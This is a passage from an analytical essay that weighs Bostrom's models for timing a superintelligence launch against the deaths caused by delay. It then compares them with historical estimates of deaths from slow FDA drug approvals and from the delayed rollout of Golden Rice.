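| Years of life in Bostrom's basic timing model | 2.5% of people, each losing up to 1,400 years | 2.2 |
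| Impersonal view, with a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.1% of the future | 0.09 |
| Impersonal view, with a safe future of a billion years | a billionth of the future | 0.0000001 |

Counting lives treats the deaths of a 90-year-old and a child as equal losses. If AI stopped ageing, this would be nearly right, since either could have lived for centuries. If AI medicine gave each person it saved only another ten years, the comparison would favour delay more, because a catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person. The break-even point would then be about 0.17 percentage points, even if AI averted every death.

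Nobody knows whether a year of delay would lower the risk by this much, because nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe, let alone how fast safety research reduces it. If research removes a tenth of a 10 per cent risk in a year, the risk falls by one percentage point, which is enough to justify the delay in every row except Bostrom's. If it removes a twentieth, the risk falls by half a point, which justifies the delay if AI would avert one death in ten but not if it would avert them all.

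### Which losses are final

Deaths during a delay are as irreversible for the victims as deaths in a catastrophe, even if better medicine arrives later. But a government that waits a year can still launch the AI the following year, while nobody can go back and delay a launch that has killed everyone. Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

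Suppose a finished AI system is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, for an overall risk of 10 per cent. A year of testing would reveal which it is, and five more years of work would cut a dangerous system's risk to 1 per cent. Suppose, too, that a launched system would prevent all other deaths. If it were launched at once, an expected 10 per cent of humanity would die. If the launch waited six years whatever the tests showed, about 5 per cent would die, mostly during the wait. If it waited one year for the tests, and another five only if the system proved dangerous, about 3 per cent would die. With eight billion people, acting on the test results would save about 150 million more lives than waiting six years regardless.

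In Bostrom's more elaborate version, the system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, which average 50. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A test before any safety work would lower the average estimate to about 20 per cent if the system passed and raise it to about 80 if it failed. The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed launch date. The gains from testing are small, which Bostrom attributes to the tests in his model being rare and insensitive.

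Waiting has option value only if people learn something during the wait that can change what they do, and they keep the power to choose. If a rival would launch anyway, or if officials would approve the system whatever the tests showed, a year's delay leads to more deaths and brings no benefit. People can also learn without waiting. Companies that release AI in small steps learn from how each version is used and can withdraw a system that misbehaves, as long as the harm is small enough to survive. Bostrom's models have a single launch, although he says the real process may be gradual and expects the same considerations to apply.

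### The launch test and acceptable risk

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected to the 97 per cent figure. He cited a footnote in which Bostrom says that p could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would just about pass the test. The reader thought almost everyone would find such a launch horrible. He added that the gamble in Bostrom's version is worse, because if everyone dies, no one is left to have descendants.

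Bostrom replied that the test shows only when a launch would raise average life expectancy, not how much risk is acceptable. It does not account for how the years of life are distributed or whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their fortieth. He also suggested that killing a random part of humanity may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the numbers match.

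The first part of the reply is fair, and people who quote the 97 per cent as Bostrom's recommendation are misreading him. It does less to defend the later models, which allow for the declining value of extra years and can still favour a launch at a risk of around 20 per cent. The distinction in the second part, if it matters at all, seems to favour waiting. Critics of the argument for speed already say that failing to save patients is a lesser wrong than killing people, and a company whose AI system kills everyone has done more than let technology advance.

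### Children, the future and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström credits Bostrom with shaping his views on AI risk, but is dismayed that Bostrom's paper considers only how long and how well people now alive will live. Most people also want their children to do well, and many want humanity to continue after them.

Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may prefer an earlier one for hers. This works for living relatives, but as Häggström points out, it does not cover people who care about future generations. Their concern belongs in the calculation even if only existing people count, because they exist and a catastrophe would destroy something they value.

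A little concern for later generations changes the results a lot. In a test that another reader proposed online, people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. When the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best launch date in Bostrom's basic model is 8.8 years from now, with a risk of 32 per cent and a life expectancy of 774 years. Giving up a tenth of that life expectancy would move the launch to almost 22 years from now and halve the risk to 16 per cent.

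Bostrom replied online that the existing-people view is not his final position and that he wanted to see what follows from one component of a more complicated ethics. He added that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. That is probably true, but the models assume indifference to extinction, which does not follow from caring less about future people than about present ones.

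In a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well but had set it aside for later work that "might never get done". Häggström thinks such disclaimers protect Bostrom from criticism while readers still come away with the paper's slogans, and he dreads policymakers taking it literally. The abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) passed on to its readers, does state the restriction, but in the phrase "from a person-affecting stance", which means little to anyone outside philosophy. The surgery comparison is easy to understand and comes without any qualification. The critics are right about this, but the fault is in the presentation and doesn't affect the calculations.

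Häggström's other main objection is about consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, and Häggström thinks the builders of superintelligence should likewise have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban, but he finds Bostrom's silence on the subject elitist. He guesses that the average person would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. A terminally ill person might well answer differently.

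A launch puts a new danger on people who have not agreed to it, including those in countries that will have no say. A defender of speed could reply that nobody has asked dying patients to consent to a delay either, but the diseases that a faster AI industry might have cured were already a danger to them. A rule that nobody may impose a new risk without majority support would block a launch but not a pause, and a person who accepts that rule will not find the launch test very relevant.

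### Pauses that backfire or never end

Bostrom's reservations about pauses mostly concern how governments would carry them out. If an early pause achieved nothing, people might refuse a later one that mattered. Rules might add paperwork without improving safety, or drive the work to less careful countries. An exemption for national security might move the work into the armed forces. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, developers might afterwards jump suddenly to much more capable systems, with no experience of the steps in between.

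Each of these would raise the risk, and a pause that raises the risk cannot break even at any death rate. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of them is, and some depend on the pause's timing. One critic replied that the worry about pausing too early fitted the calls for a pause made in 2023 better than those made in 2026.

Bostrom thinks the danger of a pause depends on who pauses. He is least worried about a leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer and is harder to lift, particularly if it grew out of a popular movement against AI. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would prevent work from moving elsewhere, but for the same reason it could become permanent. He is more favourable to limited agreements, such as one between the United States and China to suspend large training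 runs for a fixed period, verified by inspectors.

A pause could also become permanent without anybody intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who always means to jump in a minute. The people in charge might postpone the launch each time the date arrived. Or the decision might always rest with people who are neither very old nor very ill and would rather wait a few more decades. For example, Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, has been delayed for more than twenty years.

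In Bostrom's model, the risk of catastrophe falls every year and the launch comes when the risk reaches a fixed level, so a three-year wait becomes a two-year wait after one year. One reader argued that the best wait would still be three years after that year, because the people alive then will also have 40 years left on average, and so the launch would never come. That would follow if the risk stayed the same. Slower safety research raises the level of risk at which the launch comes. An endless pause would have to come from politics, or from a risk so high that never launching is best.

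Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters if one accepts the estimate of 1,400 years. With a catastrophe risk of 10 per cent, each percentage point of probability that a delay becomes permanent reduces existing people's life expectancy as much as 0.87 points of added catastrophe risk would. That is more than the 0.68 points equivalent to the lives lost in a year's delay, even if AI would avert every death. If AI medicine would add only 20 years, the 0.87 points falls to 0.23. The problem also arises on the impersonal view. Bostrom's 2003 definition of an existential risk covers the permanent and drastic curtailment of humanity's potential as well as extinction, and a permanent ban might cause such a curtailment if people could not settle the stars without superintelligence.

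## Estimates of deaths from slow drug approval

The models above depend on how many people die because a technology came late, and nobody knows that number for AI. Researchers have been trying to estimate it for medicines since the early 1970s. They can use records of when a company applied for approval, when the FDA granted it, what the trials found, and often when patients in another country began taking the same drug.

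### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in Germany in 1957 and eventually in more than 40 countries. Thousands of women who took it in early pregnancy had babies with severe deformities. In the United States, Merrell applied to sell it in 1960, but the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage. News of the deformities ended sales worldwide in 1961. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. An article in the Cato Institute's magazine, Regulation (2024), calls her heroism a myth because she was only waiting for more information from Merrell. But a reviewer's job is to refuse approval until the information arrives, and American families benefited whatever her motives were.

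Thalidomide still reached Americans, because companies could then hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. According to the political scientist David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, some 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients. The doctors had no legal duty to tell these patients that the drug was experimental. Ten of the women who took the tablets in early pregnancy had deformed babies.

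Under a 1938 law, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, and it could start selling the drug unless the FDA objected within a fixed period. In 1962, the Kefauver-Harris amendments required companies to prove that a drug also worked, removed the FDA's deadline, and gave the agency control over trials in people. Critics such as those at Econlib find it ironic that thalidomide, a safety disaster that the old rules had largely kept out of the country, led to a test of effectiveness. That is fair, although American women had got the drug through trials, which the amendments did put under FDA control.

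### What Peltzman measured

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman made the first serious estimate of what the law cost. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year containing a new chemical compound between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman fitted a formula to the years before 1963 that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already on sale. The formula predicted about 41 a year for the later period, so he blamed the whole drop on the law.

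He then valued the missing drugs by consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would have paid for something and what they paid. From market shares and prices, he estimated that one year's new drugs gave buyers a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million after it. The difference, $42 million, would recur each year the drugs stayed in use. Treated as permanent and discounted at 10 per cent a year, its present value is $420 million.

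He weighed this against the money that the law had saved people from wasting on useless drugs. He reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors, they would have given up on the bad drugs within a few years and sales would have fallen, but sales hardly fell over four years. After this and some smaller adjustments, he put the net loss at $330 million to $400 million for each year's drugs, about the same as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions. He warned readers to treat the figures only as orders of magnitude.

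These dollar figures do not measure deaths, and Peltzman gives no death toll. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) nevertheless described the loss as one "in terms of sickness and death", which Peltzman's paper does not estimate. In a longer study, he tried to compare the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying important drugs. According to Seidman, Peltzman thought the safest conclusion was that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor delayed any extraordinary advance, though he still considered it too cautious.

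The weakest step is the assumption that doctors find out within four years whether a drug works. A doctor whose patient recovers can't tell whether the patient would have recovered anyway, and Seidman points out that without large controlled trials doctors generally learn little from experience. A useless drug can therefore keep selling for decades. After 1962, the FDA had expert panels review the drugs it had let through since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged roughly a third of some 3,400 products ineffective. Many would have been harmless in themselves, but a patient who takes a useless drug instead of one that works may die of the disease, and nobody will connect the death with the drug.

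The FDA answered Peltzman at Senate hearings in 1973. It said that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, which his formula already allowed for, and that the number of truly important new drugs had not fallen. He later replied that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a decline in these. Senator Gaylord Nelson pressed him to name one valuable drug that Americans were missing, but Peltzman, an economist, not a pharmacologist, would not.

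### The drug lag

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs on sale in Britain and the United States, assuming that the two countries had regulated drugs in much the same way before 1962. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* (1990), by its lawyer Sam Kazman, collects the results of this and later comparisons. Drugs that reached both countries between 1962 and 1965 arrived in the United States six months earlier on average. From 1966 to 1971, they arrived in Britain 15 months earlier. Of the 204 new drugs introduced in the United States between 1977 and 1987, 114 were already on sale in Britain, and had been for more than five years on average.

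The length of a delay is not enough to estimate deaths, because many new drugs differ little from old ones. Wardell therefore reviewed the medical evidence on most of the drugs and surveyed doctors. British doctors thought the drugs were important, and most American doctors had never heard of them. He also estimated that earlier access had caused only a small number of additional bad reactions in Britain.

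His best-known example was practolol, a beta blocker. Beta blockers slow the heart and lower the risk of dying after a heart attack, and Wardell calculated in 1978 that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors began using it in 1970, but its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s because they damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings. Wardell knew this but thought the harm trivial compared with the lives saved, which it was if his figure was anywhere near right. The FDA had held back beta blockers because it suspected that some of them caused tumours, not because of these injuries.

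The FDA took Wardell more seriously than Peltzman. In 1973 an FDA official told the Senate that no disease was treated better abroad. In 1974 Richard Crout, who ran the agency's drugs bureau, sat beside Wardell at another hearing and retracted the claim. By then the agency had removed its worst bottleneck, the one in heart drugs that Schmidt remembered. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official, who believed there were already enough drugs on the market, had been able to stop every approval between 1968 and 1972.

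Critics also compare how often regulators later withdrew drugs they had approved. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, from a website that opposes compulsory FDA approval, cites a 1995 study that found about 3 per cent of approved drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons in the United States, 3 per cent in Spain and 4 per cent in Britain. The website concludes that American patients waited longer and were no safer. In a later comparison, *How safe are new drugs?* reports 4.2 per cent for Canada and 2.9 per cent for the United States. These rates rule out a large excess of dangerous drugs in the faster countries. They cannot show much more, because a drug that harmed fifty people counts the same as one that harmed fifty thousand, and useless drugs that stayed on sale are left out.

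By the late 1990s the FDA took an average of 1.4 years to decide on an application, about half as long as a decade earlier, and researchers suggested that the lag might be disappearing. Most of the large death estimates still cited cover the 1960s to the 1980s.

### One late approval, rebuilt

Kazman described the victims of slow approval as invisible and faceless, but the phrase "invisible graveyard" came later. The economist Alex Tabarrok used it in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), a blog post that the Foundation for Economic Education reprinted. Its origin is uncertain, because a 2018 blog post, *Well, Baby-O, it's not exactly Mai-Thais and Yahtzee out here*, credits it to a "Prof Williams". Tabarrok later wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that the graveyards contain the victims of both "drug lag" and "drug loss". Drug loss is when nobody develops a drug because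 testing costs too much. Researchers can estimate deaths from lag using the results of the drug's own trials. Lost drugs have no trials, so researchers have to guess how well they would have worked, as they do for cures that a future AI might find.

Kazman's estimate for streptokinase, which dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks, is the easiest to reproduce. The FDA approved the drug for injection into a vein in November 1987, two years after the application. About 700,000 Americans a year went into hospital with heart attacks, and 9 per cent of them, or 63,000, died there. Trials had shown that streptokinase reduced such deaths by 18 per cent. On these figures, it would have saved about 11,300 lives a year, which Kazman rounds to 11,000, or 22,000 over the two years.

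Kazman anticipates the objection that doctors take time to adopt a new drug. He argues that whatever level of use a drug reaches a year after approval, it would have reached that level earlier had the FDA been quicker. This is right, so slow adoption doesn't reduce the number of deaths from a delay. But he also assumes that every heart attack patient would eventually get streptokinase, which was never possible because it has to be given within hours and is dangerous for people prone to bleeding. And he counts the whole two years as delay, as though the FDA could have approved the drug on the day the application arrived. The table changes these two assumptions and keeps the rest.

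| Patients who would have received the drug | Delay that the FDA could have avoided | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All | Two years | 22,700 |
| One in three | Two years | 7,600 |
| One in three | One year | 3,800 |
| One in three | Six months | 1,900 |

The hardest part of the streptokinase delay to defend is the six months between the FDA's advisers recommending approval and the agency granting it. The estimate for those six months alone is nearly 2,000 deaths. The worst American drug disaster before 1962, a poisonous medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 107 people. The true figure for streptokinase is probably somewhat lower than the estimate, because the FDA had approved the drug in 1982 for injection directly into the coronary arteries, and doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug in ways the FDA has not approved.

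Kazman's other examples are less secure. Misoprostol prevents stomach ulcers in people who take a lot of aspirin or similar painkillers, and he estimates that nine and a half months of review led to 8,000 to 15,000 deaths. He multiplies the yearly deaths from such ulcers by the 94 per cent reduction in ulcers, which assumes that the drug prevents fatal ulcers as effectively as mild ones. The Daily Signal's figure of as many as 100,000 deaths from the beta blocker delay comes from multiplying an FDA estimate of "up to" 17,000 lives a year by about six years, although one beta blocker, propranolol, was on the American market throughout.

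All these examples also share a bias, since Kazman picked drugs that turned out to work. The same reviewers, taking the same time, also evaluated drugs that turned out to be ineffective or deadly, and an audit of successful drugs leaves out the benefit of that work. In 1987 the FDA's advisers refused to recommend another clot-dissolving drug, TPA, until its maker had shown that patients lived longer. The journal *Science* objected that a drug that dissolves clots should not have to prove this. Two years later, a large American trial tested drugs that doctors were giving to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats. The drugs did so, but patients taking them died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. TPA did turn out to save lives, but it was reasonable for the advisers to ask for proof.

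### Whether faster approval made drugs less safe

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Reviews became much faster, which let researchers study whether the speed led to harm. In studies published in 2002 and 2008, the economist Mary Olson found that drugs the FDA reviewed more quickly later had more reports of serious side effects, including hospitalizations and deaths.

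Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before an FDA deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter corrected them but kept his conclusion, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*. In the corrected figures, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 per cent chance of severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result noticeably.

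In a larger analysis, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that decisions cluster just before deadlines and that drugs approved then have more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this data set also contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. The link between deadlines and harm is still disputed.

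Even if Carpenter is right, it doesn't follow that reviews should be slower. A drug approved in the last week before its deadline has been reviewed for longer than one approved months before its deadline, so the problem would be haste at the end. According to Psychiatric Times, he and his colleagues recommended more staff and less reliance on deadlines, which they thought would keep reviews just as quick. Some harms are also too rare for any realistic review to catch. The blog Slate Star Codex gives the example of nefazodone, an antidepressant that caused about one case of liver failure for every 300,000 patients who took it for a year. At that rate, a trial with 500 patients would have one case about every 600 years on average.

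The last-minute approvals that CTV News listed include Vioxx, a painkiller sold for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham's figure depends on a model, as Kazman's does, but it casts doubt on an older comparison. Dale Gieringer estimated in 1985 that FDA delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade, and that the agency's extra strictness prevented only 5,000 to 10,000 casualties. He based the second figure on known drug disasters in countries with looser rules. Vioxx, whose harm was hard to notice because heart disease is common, may alone have done more harm than his upper estimate for a decade.

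In 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs after the 1992 reform had saved 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, and that at most 56,000 life-years had been lost to drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn. This is probably the best evidence that the faster reviews were worth it, although the estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

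The case for speed is easier to make with the covid vaccines. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that their quick approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. It adds that people who cannot get an approved treatment turn to unproven ones outside the FDA's control, a harm of delay that the older estimates omit. In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher scheme meant to cut some reviews from ten or twelve months to one or two. If drugs approved under the scheme resemble Vioxx, their problems may take years to appear.

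### How much proof to demand

An ineffective drug can do well in a trial by luck. By convention, the FDA accepts about a 2.5 per cent chance of this. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked what chance it should accept to minimise the total harm from wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

A simplified version shows how the answer depends on the disease. Suppose that half of the drugs in trials work, and that a trial is large enough to detect nine out of ten of those at the usual threshold. Let R be the harm of approving a useless drug divided by the harm of refusing a good one. The trial result, measured in standard errors, should then have to exceed

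1.62 + ln(R) / 3.24.

If wrongly approving a drug is as bad as wrongly refusing one, the regulator should accept about a 5 per cent chance of approving a useless drug. The conventional 2.5 per cent is right if a wrongful approval is three times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The chance should be 1 per cent if a wrongful approval is ten times as bad, and 18 per cent if the disease is so deadly that a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful approval.

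Isakov and her colleagues estimated the harms from data on how much death and disability each disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, they calculated a threshold of roughly 25 per cent, ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, which is often slow, the threshold was less than 2 per cent, slightly stricter than current practice. Tabarrok reads their work as showing that the FDA is far too conservative, especially for severe diseases. Slate Star Codex says that studies of this kind always find it too conservative, but a reader of the blog noticed that the prostate result is an exception. The calculation supports varying the standard by disease more than lowering it in general.

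### Products that nobody can withdraw

Regulators can be lenient with a drug for a deadly disease partly because they can withdraw it if it proves harmful. Thalidomide injured thousands of children before doctors stopped prescribing it. Peltzman could reasonably suggest accepting a somewhat higher chance of such tragedies in return for faster advances, because over several decades the gains from many good drugs would make up for the harm from one bad one. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no later gains to make up for it.

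Under the formula, the worse a wrongful approval is relative to a wrongful refusal, the stronger the evidence needed for approval. If a wrongful approval were a million times as bad, the same trial would lead the regulator to approve only about four in a thousand good products. The regulator would need a much more informative test to avoid refusing almost everything.

That result still assumes that half of the products are bad. If bad products were a million times rarer than good ones, the two factors would cancel and the regulator could go back to accepting a 5 per cent chance of error. Drug regulators can estimate such odds from the thousands of compounds that companies have already tested and the 3 or 4 per cent of approvals that had to be reversed. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and nobody can run a controlled trial that gives the AI to only half of the world.

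## Estimates of deaths from the delay of Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically engineered to supply vitamin A. No country grows it commercially, so researchers can't estimate deaths from its delay by looking at a country that adopted it earlier, as they often can with drugs. Instead, they have to estimate how much of it children would have eaten and how much it would have helped them. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) did this for India in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, and Olvera (2026) did it for eleven countries in *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard*.

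### The deficiency and the rice

The body needs vitamin A for sight, growth and defence against infection. People get it from animal foods and breast milk, or make it from beta carotene, a pigment in carrots, squash and green leaves. Children who eat little besides white rice get too little vitamin A and beta carotene. According to PhilRice's *Malusog Rice Q&As* (2025), a guide from the Philippine state institute developing the rice, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 190 million preschool children lack vitamin A. Up to 500,000 go blind each year, and half of them die within a year.

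Children with vitamin A deficiency who keep their sight are also more likely to die of measles, diarrhoea and other infections. Doctors record the infection as the cause of death, so the records don't link these deaths to the deficiency or to whatever caused it.

Rice plants make beta carotene in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, working in Switzerland and Germany, produced a prototype that also makes it in the grain. The first version contained only about 1.6 micrograms per gram, and in 2005 researchers described plants with more than ten times as much. The content fell when breeders crossed the trait into varieties that farmers grow. Field measurements of the current version, GR2E, gave about 3.6 micrograms per gram in the Philippines and about 9 in Bangladesh. The inventors donated the technology for use by poor farmers, who can save and replant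 the seed.

### Approval, a court order and an appeal

Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States found Golden Rice safe to eat in 2017 and 2018, and Philippine regulators did the same in December 2019. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it. The first harvest, from 17 sites in late 2022, was more than 100 tons, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *From potential to progress* (2023). PhilRice hoped that within five to eight years Golden Rice would make up a tenth of the national rice crop, enough to supply every household short of vitamin A.

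In October 2022 Greenpeace, the farmer and scientist network MASIPAG, and other opponents asked the Philippine Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a legal remedy against environmental damage. The court issued the writ in April 2023 and sent the case to the Court of Appeals for hearings. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit and ordered PhilRice to stop. The decision also froze new approvals of every other modified crop, but in August the court limited the order to Golden Rice and a pest-resistant eggplant (BusinessWorld, *Court of Appeals narrows scope of GMO ruling after gov't motion*). PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court that October. Olvera listed the case as pending in 2026, and the Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled since.

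In April 2026, Philippine regulators approved a different modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, for planting, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). Bangladesh's government has had an application to grow Golden Rice since 2017 and has neither approved nor refused it.

### What the court and Greenpeace objected to

The Court of Appeals questioned the two sides' expert witnesses together and found that they disagreed on whether the rice was safe for people and the environment. It then applied the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious and irreversible environmental harm is a reason to act against it. GMA News' *CA halts release of modified rice, eggplant* quotes the judges as putting the burden of proof "on those desiring to change the status quo". Planting could resume once the agencies had shown that the rice was safe and met the legal requirements.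 The court also told the agencies to improve their risk assessment and monitoring.

The foreign approvals do not fully answer the court because they assessed whether the rice is safe to eat, and barely addressed what happens when Filipino farmers plant it beside other varieties. PhilRice did test this, and reports no unusual effects on pests, weeds or pollen. The country's science academy, NAST PHL, also objected that the ruling "unnecessarily delays" useful innovations (*766 more national scientists, academicians and top scientists signed*, 2024). The larger problem with the judges' rule is that the status quo also harms people. In the government's 2018–19 survey, 15.5 per cent of Filipino children under five, about two million, were deficient in vitamin A. Requiring proof only from those who want change makes a wrongful refusal appear harmless.

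In 2005 Greenpeace objected that a two-year-old would need to eat about three kilograms of Golden Rice a day, that cheaper remedies existed, and that the industry was using the rice to help introduce other modified crops. After the 2024 ruling, a Greenpeace campaigner said that modified crops had never been proven safe and had held back farming that leaves farmers in control of their seeds (TRT World, *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*). In June 2026 MASIPAG made a broader argument against the iron and zinc rice, attributing malnutrition to poverty, rising prices and falling real wages, which a new seed does not change (Davao Today, *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*).

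The worry about control of seeds does not apply well to this rice, since its inventors gave it away. MASIPAG is right about poverty, but a poor child with enough vitamin A is still better off than one without it. The three-kilogram claim was based on a child with no other source of the vitamin, though it was not absurd. Based on Olvera's figures for losses in storage and cooking, a young child would need about 620 grams of uncooked rice a day to get all their vitamin A from today's version, roughly five times what an Indian child eats.

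The opponents' strongest argument is that nobody has shown that eating the rice every day reduces vitamin A deficiency. PhilRice relies on calculations and a 2016 simulation, and says an independent body will run a study of this. A trial in children, published in 2012, found that the rice supplied vitamin A very efficiently. The journal retracted the paper in 2015 because the researchers had not disclosed that the rice was genetically modified, but it did not dispute the results.

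### Ten lost years in India

Wesseler and Zilberman took their figures for India from earlier work by the economist Alexander Stein and colleagues, who put the yearly burden of vitamin A deficiency there at about 2.3 million DALYs. In Stein's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of these a year, or 9 per cent, which comes to 2.04 million over ten years. After discounting at 3 per cent a year, Wesseler and Zilberman got 1.42 million, which they reported as about 1.4 million life-years lost over the decade from 2002.

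Some people have since misreported the figure as 1.4 million lives, which is more than twenty times too high. The paper mentions about 71,600 child deaths a year. This must be the total from vitamin A deficiency in India, because 204,000 life-years divided among that many children would be less than three years each. If Golden Rice prevented 9 per cent of these deaths, it would save about 6,400 children a year, and a ten-year delay would lead to about 64,000 deaths.

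Most of those deaths would probably have come after the ten-year delay, because new seed spreads slowly and the delay pushes the whole spread back by ten years. The paper's totals reflect this. Discounting 204,000 life-years a year for ten years at 3 per cent gives 1.77 million. The paper's lower figure of 1.42 million fits a seed that takes about seven years to reach half its eventual spread. On that reading, if Indian farmers had started growing Golden Rice in 2002, they would have saved roughly 600,000 life-years by 2012.

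### The US$199 million a year

Wesseler and Zilberman tried to explain why a government would refuse a crop that was so cheap to introduce. They valued each DALY at US$500, which they call low, and estimated that the rice would bring India net benefits with a present value of US$2,764 million. They reason that a government that still waits must see some further cost, such as environmental damage or trouble at the next election. They call this a perceived cost and treat it as irreversible once the government has approved the rice.

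They used a real-option model, which includes the option value of waiting. The government can approve the rice now or wait until it learns whether its worries are justified. It has a 10 per cent chance of learning this each year, so it expects to wait ten years, and it believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the worries are unfounded. If it waits, it approves the rice only if it learns that they are.

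Approving now is worth US$2,764 million minus the perceived cost. Waiting is worth half of the US$2,764 million, reduced by discounting because the benefits come late, or about US$1,067 million. Waiting is therefore the better choice if the perceived cost is more than the difference, about US$1,697 million. In general, writing B for the net benefits, μ for the discount rate, h for the yearly chance of learning the answer and q for the probability that the worries are unfounded, the government waits if the perceived cost exceeds

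B × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h).

Spread over ten years with interest, US$1,697 million comes to US$199 million a year.

The paper misleadingly presents this US$199 million as an indicator of the opposition's economic power. It is the smallest perceived cost that would make India's delay rational in the model. Nobody measured what Indian officials feared, what the campaign spent or whether it changed any decision. The same inputs would give the same figure even if India had delayed because the seed wasn't ready or the paperwork was slow.

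The figure also depends on guesses. It would fall to about US$99 million if the government thought there was a 90% chance that its worries were unfounded, and it rises to US$1,360 million under Stein's optimistic scenario.

The model is more useful for explaining when protest works. Suppose the government's perceived cost of approving the rice is US$1.5 billion. If it expects an answer in ten years, the threshold is US$1.7 billion and it approves the rice. If it expects an answer in two years, the threshold drops to about US$1.46 billion and it waits. A new objection therefore has the most effect when a decision is close and people expect the matter to be settled soon. Wesseler and Zilberman think that opponents of modified crops in many countries have acted accordingly.

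### Deaths in eleven countries

Olvera, research director at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, estimates that the delay killed about 106,000 children between 2006 and 2024, 79,000 of them in India. Her range for the total is 71,000 to 141,000. She published her code and inputs.

For India, Olvera assumes that a young child eats 30 per cent of the average adult's portion, or about 119 grams of rice a day. At 6.3 micrograms of beta carotene per gram, the midpoint of the two field measurements, that portion starts with about 750 micrograms. She assumes that 65 per cent survives storage and that 60 per cent of the remainder survives cooking, which leaves about 290. The body turns every 3.8 micrograms of beta carotene into one of vitamin A, so the child gets 77 micrograms of vitamin A, or 19 per cent of the 400 needed each day.

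She then estimates how many child deaths the deficiency causes, assuming that deficient children are 1.75 times as likely to die as others. She subtracts the children whom vitamin A capsules already protect, and assumes that Golden Rice spreads gradually to at most 70 per cent of the rice it could replace, reaching half that share after eight years. The Philippines would have started in 2006, India in 2009 and Tanzania, the last, in 2013. Her range comes from capsule trials, which suggest that vitamin A cuts child deaths by 12 to 24 per cent, and her headline figure uses the midpoint.

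Her estimate of the benefit of a small dose is less visible but matters a great deal. She assumes that supplying 19 per cent of the daily need prevents 37 per cent of the deaths that a full supply would prevent. This is plausible, because the first doses of a missing nutrient usually help most, but she lists the exact curve as an estimate.

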